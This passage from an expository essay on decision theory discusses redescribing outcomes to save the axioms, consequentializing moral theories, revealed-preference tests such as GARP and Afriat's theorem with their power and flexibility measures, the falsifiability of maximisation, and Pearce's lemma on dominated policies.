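Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the defence applies regret selectively. A person who took the sure million and saw ball 7 drawn would regret missing $5 million, yet nobody relabels that outcome. They therefore tried applying regret everywhere. A standard regret rule compares, ball by ball, what an option pays with what its rival would have paid, and picks the option whose largest regret is smaller. In both pairs, the regret is $1 million on ball 11 and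 $4 million on balls 1 to 10, so the rule cannot favour the sure million in one pair and the five-million ticket in the other.

Disappointment explains the popular choices better than regret does, because it compares a result with what the same option pays on average. The mixed gamble averages $1.39 million and the five-million ticket $500,000, so ball 11 is much more disappointing for the holder of the mixed gamble. A rule based on disappointment can reproduce the popular choices, but only by letting the value of a result depend on what other balls would have paid, which violates the sure-thing principle for sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that regret preserves the principle and disappointment explains the choices, but neither does both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still prefer to keep the simple expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function, though he grants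 that this may prove impractical for regret.

### The last apple and the cowardly holiday

Redescription can also remove violations that do not involve chance. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks the contraction property, which requires someone who chooses an option from a larger menu to choose it again from a smaller menu that still contains it. Under this rule, removing the second apple should not lead the guest to take nothing. But at a dinner table, taking the last apple is different from taking an apple and leaving one. Once these count as different outcomes, neither menu contains the other, so the contraction property no longer applies to the two choices.

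Baccelli and Mongin describe another way to handle manners, which the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura developed for choices under social norms. The description of the apple stays the same, but politeness removes some options from the menu before the guest chooses. This accounts for politeness in the list of available policies instead of in the utility function.

Another of Sen's examples looks similar but works differently. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the only alternative is not to go, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns from the longer menu that people in the house use cocaine, which she did not know when she accepted the first invitation. This change in her beliefs explains the reversal, so we don't need to assume that she has a special taste for short menus.

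*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out an example about transitivity from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he sees that choice as cultured. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, yet he has a good reason for each of them. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience are different outcomes, his preferences form a ranking, from best to worst: home with a clear conscience, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

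Filipović compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb can be made as consistent as Maurice in the same way, by splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. Any cycle in which someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* can be removed by splitting *A* according to the alternative.

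### Which distinctions may count

Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement unless something limits how finely outcomes can be split. Some decision theorists had already seen this problem in the Allais case. Howard Raiffa complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky warned that without constraints on how outcomes are described, expected utility theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

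Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An equivalent remedy allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in this way. Broome's test is whether the difference affects how good the outcome is. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may treat staying at home out of cowardice as a separate outcome. If Volkswagen being on the list makes owning Fiat shares neither better nor worse, Herb may not treat owning them with and without Volkswagen on the list as different outcomes, and his preferences are irrational.

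This gives transitivity something to exclude, but it has a consequence that many decision theorists do not want to accept. They usually follow David Hume, who held that reason cannot condemn a desire, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. On this view, the axioms test preferences much as logic tests beliefs. As Buchak explains in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, one can check whether preferences obey the axioms without looking at what the preferences are about. Broome's remedy makes that impossible, because one must decide whether cowardice matters before one can tell whether Maurice is consistent. Broome accepts this consequence and uses it as an argument against the Humean view.

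Broome's principle calls for judgements that can be hard to make. Filipović varies the story so that Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in Broome's sense. If it does, one needs a reason why Herb's hatred doesn't do the same for Fiat. If it doesn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore a feeling he would rather avoid.

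James Dreier proposes instead that two outcomes are different if the agent actually prefers one to the other. He objects to Broome that a theorist can always think of a preference that would make someone's choices consistent, but if the person doesn't have that preference, the violation is real. An example from Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* illustrates this. Sylvester decides he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet, then finds himself writing poems, attending readings and neglecting his practice. A theorist could infer that poetry had moved to the top of his priorities. But Sylvester believes he is sacrificing his happiness and regrets it, so by his own account he is failing to maximise. If every such lapse counts as a change of priorities, no action can conflict with his priorities.

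Dreier also finds a test for Maurice. If Maurice prefers staying home with a clear conscience to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must prefer staying home with a clear conscience to mountaineering. He can never face that choice in practice, because refusing the mountains is what makes staying home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović replies that Herb can pass the same test by reporting suitable imaginary preferences, and that his shareholdings look no more sensible afterwards. Both seem right. Dreier's test can detect circular preferences, but it depends on the person's own report, and it cannot detect odd preferences that fit together. Baccelli and Mongin add that one can ask Sen's guest whether the last apple is special, whereas someone facing Allais's gambles may not understand the question about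 the two zeros.

Another approach comes from Philip Pettit's work on desire, especially *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991). In Buchak's formulation, outcomes differ only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much from Dreier's proposal, since such properties are presumably the reasons for the agent's preferences. It may still have the practical advantage of helping to predict other choices. Cowardice can be involved in many choices, so if Maurice's aversion to it is general, we would expect him to hesitate before declining a parachute jump too. The property "being on offer beside Volkswagen" is of little use for predicting Herb's choices outside his share dealing.

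Buchak herself would keep the descriptions of the outcomes and change the rule that combines utilities with probabilities. Expected utility starts with the utility of an option's worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting it. Buchak lets people give those improvements more or less weight than their probabilities, depending on how they trade security against the chance of a large gain. If someone squares the probabilities, and $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, the mixed gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, because it offers a 99 per cent chance of at least a million and a 10 per cent chance of one further unit. That is less than the sure million, which is worth 1. The five-million ticket is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, more than the one-million ticket at 0.11² = 0.0121. The rule therefore favours both popular choices while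 giving the outcome of winning nothing the same utility in every gamble.

Buchak has another reason to change the rule. Expected utility can explain caution about money only by supposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that a person who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. If outcomes are fixed as amounts of money, expected utility therefore rules out the way most people treat risk, and Buchak thinks much of what it rules out is reasonable. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of what the options are worth. Her theory still gives each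 option a single number, so it cannot justify Maurice's circular preferences.

### Rewriting a duty as a goal

Philosophers have applied redescription to whole moral theories. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Deontologists, among others, believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. To "consequentialise" an opposing theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which maximising gives the same verdicts as that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general way to do this, which is to rank, in each choice, the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. An act's outcome here includes the act itself, so breaking a promise can make the outcome worse even if it harms nobody.

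Suppose that a rule forbids killing the innocent, and that a gunman will kill two innocent people unless Ann kills one. If the best outcome is the one with the fewest killings, Ann should kill, which breaks the rule. To match the rule, the consequentialiser ranks outcomes for Ann by the number of killings she commits, so she should refuse. For the gunman, the ranking counts the gunman's killings. If Ann could prevent herself from killing two people next week by killing one today, and the rule still forbids it, her ranking today must count only the killings she commits today.

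Reproducing the rule's verdicts when outcomes are certain does not settle what the rule implies about risk. One can give killing an infinite negative value, as *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests for an absolute ban on lying. No finite benefit could then outweigh even a tiny chance of killing someone, so driving to work would be wrong if staying at home carried no such risk. A very large finite penalty also forbids Ann to kill, provided it outweighs the good she would do by killing, but it allows her to drive. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are uncertain about the results of their acts.

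### Brown's limits

If the recipe worked for every moral theory, consequentialism would be as empty as unrestricted transitivity. Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that it does not. He represents a moral theory as a function that takes any agent and any finite menu of outcomes and returns the permitted ones. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete, transitive ranking of possible worlds such that the permitted outcomes are always the top-ranked ones on the menu. Brown proved that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions. It must permit the same outcomes to every agent who faces the same menu, and it must always permit at least one. The third condition, which he calls dominance, is that if *x* is permitted and *y* is forbidden on one menu, *y* is never permitted on a menu that includes *x*.

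Satisficing utilitarianism, the view that an outcome need only be good enough, fails the dominance condition. Brown's version permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available.

| Menu | Well-being available | Least that is permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| Second | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

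No single ranking can fit both menus. On the first menu, the world with 100 is right and the world with 80 is wrong, so the ranking must put 100 above 80. On the second menu, both are right, so the ranking must rank them equally.

The failure resembles that of Sen's guest, and the outcomes can be redescribed in a similar way: "80 when 120 was possible" could be worse than "80 when at most 100 was possible". Ann's ranking and the gunman's could also be parts of one larger ranking of worlds as they relate to particular agents. Brown replies that there would then be too many rankings. Neither Ann nor the gunman could face a choice between a world as it relates to Ann and a world as it relates to the gunman, so rankings that differ only in those comparisons give the same verdicts. But consequentialists tell everyone to maximise the good, and Brown takes this to mean that exactly one thing is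 to be maximised.

A consequentialiser who gives up the "exactly one" requirement can rank outcomes separately for every agent and every menu, and can then match both satisficing and the rule against killing. But this still can't match a theory that sometimes forbids every option. If violating a right is always wrong, for example, then someone whose every option violates a right can only act wrongly. A complete, transitive ranking of a finite menu always has at least one top option, so maximising always permits something. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, in which every outcome ranks below some other and every act is therefore wrong. This abandons transitivity, the requirement that redescription preserved in Maurice's case.

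Brown regards these limits as good news for consequentialism, because a doctrine that implies an answer to whether moral dilemmas are possible has some content. He also suggests that its opponents would do better to deny that there is any one thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise, rather than make the paradoxical claim that people should sometimes do less good than they could.

### Portmore's defence and the replies

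Douglas Portmore defends consequentialising without relying on the recipe. He holds that people ought to bring about the outcome they ought to prefer. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he describes the appeal of first ranking the worlds one could bring about and then choosing the highest. Different people may have reason to prefer different outcomes. Ann has a special responsibility for what she does herself, so she ought to prefer the outcome in which the gunman kills two to the one in which she kills one.

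This ranking is set independently of the verdicts it supports. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Sergio can save only one of two groups from drowning. A parent whose child is in the smaller group ought to prefer that Sergio save that group, even if he ought to save the larger one. Since people can judge preferences separately from duties, the two can conflict. Suppose a deontological theory requires a parent to hand a daughter over to the police, but the parent ought to prefer that she stay free. Someone following the recipe would reverse the ranking of the two outcomes. Portmore must either change his mind about the preference or reject the verdict, so his consequentialism can give a different verdict from the theory it was meant to match.

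Benjamin Sachs replies that deontologists can adopt Portmore's ranking too. They can agree that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer, and still explain in their own way why killing is wrong. Other theories can also use the same method. A Kantian who thinks that right acts are those that respect humanity can match utilitarianism's verdicts by adding that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. Dreier concludes from this flexibility that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. Andrew Schroeder, grants that the verdicts can match but questions what follows from that.

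Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard argue that Portmore's version gives the wrong explanation. If gangsters will kill five people unless someone kills a sixth, the killing is surely wrong because of the sixth person's value, not because of the killer's preference for clean hands. Portmore can answer that the killer ought to have that preference because of the sixth person's value, and that the preference in turn makes the killing wrong.

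Theories that give the same verdicts can also start to give different ones when someone's beliefs change. The encyclopedia's example is a believer who thinks that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills whatever maximises pleasure. This believer and a utilitarian approve of the same acts. But the believer, if convinced that God willed the torture of children, would have to call it right, while the utilitarian's verdict would stay the same.

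## What repeated choices can rule out

Shah's function for the twitching robot and the relabelled zeros in Allais's gambles both depend on treating each choice separately. Economists who test whether people maximise utility instead fix the descriptions of the outcomes in advance, usually as quantities of goods, and look for one ranking that fits everything a person bought. This method is called revealed preference because it infers a ranking from what someone chose when other things were available.

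Paul Samuelson introduced the revealed preference method in 1938. According to Hammond's *Rationality in Economics*, it left economists with a much weaker idea of rationality than the one they had inherited. Early utilitarians expected people to maximise something definite, such as pleasure minus pain. After Samuelson, consumers counted as rational if their purchases fitted almost any stable ranking, though the purchases from just two shopping trips can violate even that requirement.

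### Two shopping trips

Suppose a buyer cares only about bread and milk and always wants more of either. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a carton of milk costs 2. The buyer takes one loaf and two cartons, written (1, 2), and pays 5. Two loaves and one carton, (2, 1), would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes (2, 1) for 5 when (1, 2) would have cost 4.

On Monday the buyer could have taken (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on a third loaf. Any utility function *u* that fits Monday's choice must therefore satisfy

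*u*(1, 2) ≥ *u*(3, 1) > *u*(2, 1).

On Tuesday the buyer could have taken (1, 2) and added a third carton, so

*u*(2, 1) ≥ *u*(1, 3) > *u*(1, 2).

No utility function can satisfy both lines, though either purchase alone would have raised no contradiction. The contradiction also depends on assuming that the buyer prefers more of each good, since otherwise a constant utility function would fit any purchases.

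### Afriat's theorem

With more than two purchases, a contradiction may appear only through a chain of comparisons. The general test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which Hal Varian introduced in 1982. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set it out as follows. Let *p*ₜ be the prices at purchase *t* and *q*ₜ the basket bought, and write *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ for what basket *s* would have cost at those prices. If *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ, the buyer could have afforded basket *s* but took basket *t*, so *t* is directly revealed preferred to *s*. If a chain of such comparisons leads from *t* to *s*, then *t* is revealed preferred to *s*. GARP requires that

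if *q*ₜ is revealed preferred to *q*ₛ, then *p*ₛ·*q*ₛ ≤ *p*ₛ·*q*ₜ.

If the records show that basket *t* is at least as good as basket *s*, the buyer must never have bought *s* when *t* was cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only restriction. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits all of them, provided that the buyer is never satiated, meaning that some slightly different basket would always be better. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers *U*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

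*U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ λₛ(*p*ₛ·*q*ₜ − *p*ₛ·*q*ₛ).

*U*ₜ is the utility of basket *t*, and λₛ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at purchase *s*. For the two shopping trips, the inequalities become *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −λ₂ and *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. A computer can search for values of *U* and λ that satisfy the inequalities by linear programming, so an economist can run the test without guessing the form of the utility function.

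When the numbers exist, they also provide a utility function that fits the data, in which the value of any basket *q* is the smallest of the quantities *U*ₛ + λₛ(*p*ₛ·*q* − *p*ₛ·*q*ₛ). This function is continuous, increasing and concave. Concavity roughly means that a mixture of baskets is at least as good as the average of the baskets mixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that no finite set of purchases can therefore show that a buyer's utility lacks any of these three properties. Hammond gives an example of preferences that lack concavity. Dinner in Milan and dinner in Rome tonight may be equally good, but half a dinner in each city is worse than either. Someone with these tastes would buy whole dinners, and a concave function can fit those purchases too.

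Other common assumptions do add testable restrictions. For instance, economists often assume that a consumer who becomes richer buys more of everything in the same proportions. Purchases can satisfy GARP and still conflict with that assumption. In that case the assumption is wrong, but the buyer may still have a stable ranking.

### Letting tastes change

The two shopping trips are no longer a problem if the buyer's tastes changed overnight. Let *x* be the number of loaves and *y* the number of cartons, and suppose utility was *x*^0.2 × *y*^0.8 on Monday and *x*^0.8 × *y*^0.2 on Tuesday. A buyer who maximises a function of this type spends a share of the budget on each good equal to that good's exponent. On Monday the buyer spends 1 on bread and 4 on milk, which buys (1, 2), and on Tuesday 4 on bread and 1 on milk, which buys (2, 1). Exponents can be chosen in this way to fit any basket that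 contains some of both goods, so a theorist who may choose a new function for each purchase can fit any sequence of such baskets.

Tastes do sometimes change. Hammond describes a teenager whose first choice is to smoke for a few years and then stop, whose second is never to start, and whose last is to smoke for life. Once addicted, the teenager prefers carrying on to stopping. A naive teenager therefore starts smoking, intending to quit, and ends up smoking for life. Hammond treats the teenager before and after addiction as two different agents. Addiction gives independent evidence for the second ranking, whereas only the purchases suggest that the buyer of bread and milk acquired new tastes on Tuesday.

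In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) studied the cases between one ranking for all choices and a separate ranking for each. They considered a person who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from *N* options, and counted the fewest rankings needed for each choice to be the best on its menu by at least one of them. Their first example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings do, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs, which may be a sign of a good kitchen, and one for the rest.

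If someone has chosen from every menu, requiring the choices to fit a single ranking rules out most patterns. With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice, and six fit some ranking. With four options there are 20,736, of which only 24 fit, or about 0.1 per cent.

At the other extreme, *N* − 1 rankings can fit every pattern of choices, so a theorist who allows that many rules out nothing. To construct them, take an option *b* that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option *a*, write a ranking that puts *a* first and *b* second. If the person chooses *a* from some menu, the ranking headed by *a* explains it. If the person chooses *b*, the menu must lack some option *x*, and the ranking headed by *x* makes *b* the best of what remains. Kalai and colleagues proved that when *N* is large, allowing any fewer rankings rules out nearly all patterns.

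Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rankings is only a crude guide to how good an explanation is. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine from a list of *N* wines, explaining their choices takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, which is four for a list of 16 wines and ten for a list of 1,000. Anyone who knows the context can explain the same choices more simply by saying that the customer distrusts the cheapest bottle. Kalai and colleagues deliberately left such context out because they wanted a measure that used only the choices.

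### How hard the test is to pass

A buyer who passes GARP may have a stable ranking or may have had little opportunity to fail. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars suggested measuring the test's power by simulating shoppers who choose at random and calculating the share who violate the axiom.

The two shopping trips are a test with low power. Suppose a random shopper can buy fractions of a loaf or carton and is equally likely to choose any point on each day's budget line. Monday's basket would have been affordable on Tuesday only if it contained at most 5/3 loaves, which has probability one third. Tuesday's basket would have been affordable on Monday with the same probability. A violation requires both, so only one random shopper in nine fails. Repetition raises the power quickly. With five trips at each set of prices, about 75 per cent of random shoppers fail, and with ten, about 97 per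 cent do.

Rising incomes can reduce the test's power to zero. If the buyer had 12 to spend on Tuesday, they could afford every basket on Monday's budget line that day, but they could not have afforded any basket on Tuesday's line on Monday. GARP would then hold whatever the buyer chose. Household surveys often have this weakness, because budgets can change by more than relative prices do.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, therefore argue that a high pass rate may mean either that economic theory succeeds or that "almost anything goes". They use a measure from Reinhard Selten, which subtracts the share of all possible data sets that would pass from the share of people who actually pass. If 95 per cent of real shoppers passed the test with two trips, the score would be about 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, hardly better than chance. The same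 pass rate over ten trips at each set of prices would score about 0.92. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey that followed Spanish households over time, and concluded that it can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs.

An experimenter can also increase the power by choosing later budgets based on earlier choices. Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, note that a powerful test with two goods needs a budget line that passes through two baskets the person has already chosen. Suppose the buyer took (3, 1) on Monday and (1, 3) on Tuesday, which is consistent. On Wednesday each good costs 1 and the buyer has 4 to spend, so both earlier baskets are just affordable. If the buyer now takes more than three loaves, GARP fails, because the new basket would have cost less than 5 on Monday, when the buyer chose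 (3, 1) instead. GARP also fails if the buyer takes less than one loaf, by the same reasoning applied to Tuesday. A random shopper would fail half the time on this third trip alone.

Economists can also use revealed preference to forecast the third trip. Knowing only the first two purchases, they can predict before Wednesday that the buyer will take between one and three loaves. This range is wide but excludes half the budget line. Crawford and De Rock explain that further observations can only narrow such a range or leave it unchanged.

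### How close people come

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a person who makes many choices will probably fail it. Economists therefore often report Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how much every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The index is 1 for a consistent buyer. In the bread and milk example it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80 per cent of the money spent.

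*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which uses such axioms to evaluate choices without labelled right answers, warns that the converse does not quite hold, because the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a buyer takes (3, 1) when both goods cost 1, and then takes (1, 3) when bread costs 1 and milk costs 2. At the first prices, both baskets cost 4. At the second, the chosen basket costs 7 and the other costs 5. These choices violate GARP, but any cut to the first budget, however small, would make (1, 3) unaffordable and remove the contradiction, so the index is still 1.

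In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured the consistency of choices made by more than a thousand adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person faced 25 budget lines and, on each line, divided money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The price of a payoff in each account varied between lines. The average efficiency index was about 0.88, so most people came fairly close to maximising some utility function, though many were not fully consistent.

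The scores varied considerably. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This correlation suggests that the experiment measured something relevant to decisions outside it, but it does not establish that consistent choices make people richer.

A high score is still only weak evidence that a person's objective is sensible. Someone who always put everything into the first account would be perfectly consistent, but whenever payoffs in the second account were cheaper, they could have had the same chance of a larger sum by putting everything there instead. Hammond argues more generally that consistency cannot be enough for rationality, because a person could be perfectly consistent in minimising what it is rational to maximise.

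### How much a formula excludes

GARP allows any utility function that is never satiated. Applied economists usually choose a particular formula with a few adjustable parameters, and it is often unclear how much behaviour such a formula can fit. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures this by fitting the formula to randomly generated patterns of behaviour that obey a basic rule, such as preferring more money to less. For each pattern, the error of the best-fitting version of the formula is divided by the error of a simple benchmark. The average of these ratios is the formula's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the formula fits every pattern perfectly and 1 if it never does better than the benchmark.

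Completeness measures how well the formula predicts real behaviour, as the share of the possible improvement over the benchmark that it achieves. A complete formula has captured a real regularity if it is also restrictive, but otherwise it might have fitted whatever people did.

Their main application is to 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. The data record the sure sum that people considered as good as each lottery, and the benchmark is the lottery's average payoff. They tested cumulative prospect theory, which values a lottery with a larger prize *z* and a smaller prize *y* at

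*w*(*p*) × *z*^α + (1 − *w*(*p*)) × *y*^α,

where *p* is the probability of the larger prize and *w* replaces it with a decision weight. One parameter, α, bends the value of money, and two others determine the shape of *w*. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, the formula reduces to expected utility with a one-parameter utility function.

| What the theorist may adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
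| Value of money and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Value of money and one weighting parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Both weighting parameters only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory predicts real choices almost as well as anything could, but it also fits random data fairly well, with an error less than a third of the benchmark's. Fixing α at 1 makes the theory much more restrictive and reduces its accuracy only slightly. The version of expected utility tested rules out far more than the others, including much of what people actually do. These figures depend on the lotteries and on how the researchers generate the random data. With slightly different random data, the restrictiveness of the full version of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and on lotteries with three prizes it was 0.50. Restrictiveness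 can't be inferred from the number of parameters alone. Fudenberg and colleagues found that two models of how people play unfamiliar games had the same number of parameters but differed substantially in restrictiveness.

Theorists can also exclude behaviour by fixing parameter values before they see the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested this by drawing parameters from the range that earlier studies made plausible. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the usual parameter values excluded most of what the formulas allowed. With parameters drawn from that range, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. A theory of disappointment aversion kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all its apparent success came from fitting. The trade-off between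 flexibility and fit also disappeared once the theories used their usual parameter values. Prospect theory then ruled out about as much behaviour as disappointment aversion did and predicted far better.

### Whether anything could refute maximisation

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981, and again in *Principles of Economics* (1992), that evidence could never refute the hypothesis that people maximise. Properly stated, he says, the hypothesis is that every decision-maker maximises something. Nobody can verify it, because nobody can examine every decision-maker. Nobody can refute it either, because a critic who produces someone who apparently maximises nothing must show that the person is not maximising any objective, however strange. Boland does not think this makes the hypothesis a tautology, since it could be false. He calls it metaphysical because economists treat it as beyond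 question and look for a maximising explanation of whatever they observe.

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, replied that the statement can be falsified despite its form. Three circular choices among fixed options, like the fruit trader's, would refute it. The critic need not examine each of the infinitely many candidate utility functions, because the three choices exclude them all.

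*Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) gives a comic example of the same form. Suppose someone claims that every person brought up outside a clinic breathed some air pollutant in infancy that makes everyone exposed to it so early completely bald by the age of 25. One such person who is older than 25 and has hair refutes the claim, even though, like Boland's statement, it asserts that something unspecified exists. Boland concedes in a note that his statement may become refutable if the economist specifies what kind of function the person maximises, for example one that gives a transitive ranking.

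Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless agree with Boland's conclusion, for a different reason. They describe a consumer who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and the reverse on hot ones. These choices contradict each other unless the observer includes the weather in the description of each option. Outside a fully controlled experiment, an observer can never be sure of having listed every feature that matters to the person. A violation may therefore mean that the person is inconsistent or that the observer has described the options wrongly. Passing the test is also inconclusive, because the person might fail it under the correct description.

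In a game, even a correct list of a player's available moves is not enough to tell whether a change in the player's choice reflects a change in objective. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game in which a player with a fixed objective chooses *a* from *a*, *b* and *c*, but chooses *c* when *b* is removed. Removing *b* changes what the opponent can expect the player to do, so the opponent also plays differently, and *c* becomes the better reply.

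Every test of maximisation thus tests a joint hypothesis, which combines the claim that a person has a stable ranking with a description of the options. Dasgupta and colleagues recognise that this difficulty affects empirical tests in general. The joint hypothesis can still be refuted. The two shopping trips refute the claim that the buyer has one unchanging ranking of baskets of bread and milk and always likes more of each. They don't show which part of that claim to give up, but some replacements can also be refuted. An observer who explains the stew by the weather has to expect stew on the next cold day, whereas one who treats stew on each date as a separate option makes no such prediction.

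## Keeping the objective fixed and changing the beliefs

Even when the utility function is fixed, a theorist can justify many policies by choosing the beliefs. For example, a walker who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is dry may expect the forecast to be wrong. Other policies are not optimal under any belief.

### A compromise that no belief supports

Suppose a government's only objective is to lift as many families as possible out of poverty, and it can choose from three measures. A minimum wage (A) works if employers can afford to pay more, but leads to job losses if they cannot. A wage top-up from the treasury (B) works if employers cannot afford to pay more, but if they can, they cut wages and keep the difference. A compromise (C) combines a smaller version of each. The figures are invented and give the net number of families helped, in thousands.

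| Measure | Employers can pay | Employers cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| A: minimum wage | 10 | 0 |
| B: wage top-up | 0 | 10 |
| C: compromise | 4 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability that employers can pay. The expected value of A is 10*p*, that of B is 10(1 − *p*), and that of C is 4. For any *p*, either A or B is worth at least 5, so C is never the best choice, whatever the government believes. Yet neither A nor B is better than C in both states, since each achieves nothing in one of them.

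A random mixture of A and B beats C in both states. If the government tosses a fair coin to decide between A and B, the expected number of families is 5,000 whether or not employers can pay. C is therefore strictly dominated, which means that some other option, or some random mixture of options, is better in every state. The argument doesn't require anyone to toss the coin. The mixture's value is an average of the values of A and B, so at least one of them must also beat C. An official who proposes C is therefore wrong whatever the value of *p*, though *p* determines which of A and B beats it.

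Suppose a better-designed compromise helps 6 in each state. It does at least as well as A when *p* is at most 0.6 and at least as well as B when *p* is at least 0.4, so it is optimal from 0.4 to 0.6. (If it helped exactly 5, it would be optimal only when *p* is 0.5, where all three policies tie.) "We don't know whether employers can pay, so let's split the difference" is therefore a good argument for this compromise when *p* is near 0.5, but a bad argument for the first compromise at any *p*.

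The general result, Pearce's lemma, is that in a problem with finitely many options and states, an option is optimal under some belief if and only if it is not strictly dominated. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) studies what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. In a game, the states each player is uncertain about are the other players' moves. With several opponents, the lemma holds only if a player may believe that the opponents' moves are correlated.

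When the better compromise is available, an official who thinks *p* is 0.8 should support the minimum wage, and one who thinks it is 0.2 should support the top-up. As in Friedman's account of the real dispute, they share a goal and differ only in their predictions. The lemma applies to any beliefs, including ones an official adopts because they suit a favourite policy, so no beliefs can justify the compromise that helps only 4.

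### Drawing the proof

One direction of the lemma is easy to prove. If a mixture of options is better than a given option in every state, then under any belief the mixture is better on average, and so is at least one of the options in it. It is harder to prove the other direction, that every undominated option is optimal under some belief.

On a graph, each measure is a point. The horizontal axis shows how many families it helps if employers can pay, and the vertical axis shows how many it helps if they cannot. A is at 10 on the horizontal axis and B is at 10 on the vertical axis. Mixtures of A and B fill the line between them, and mixtures that include C fill the triangle with corners at the three points.

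A belief appears on this graph as a set of parallel lines sloping downwards. Each line joins points with the same expected value, and the lines are steeper when *p* is higher. The best option under a belief is the last point of the triangle that one of these lines touches as it slides up and to the right.

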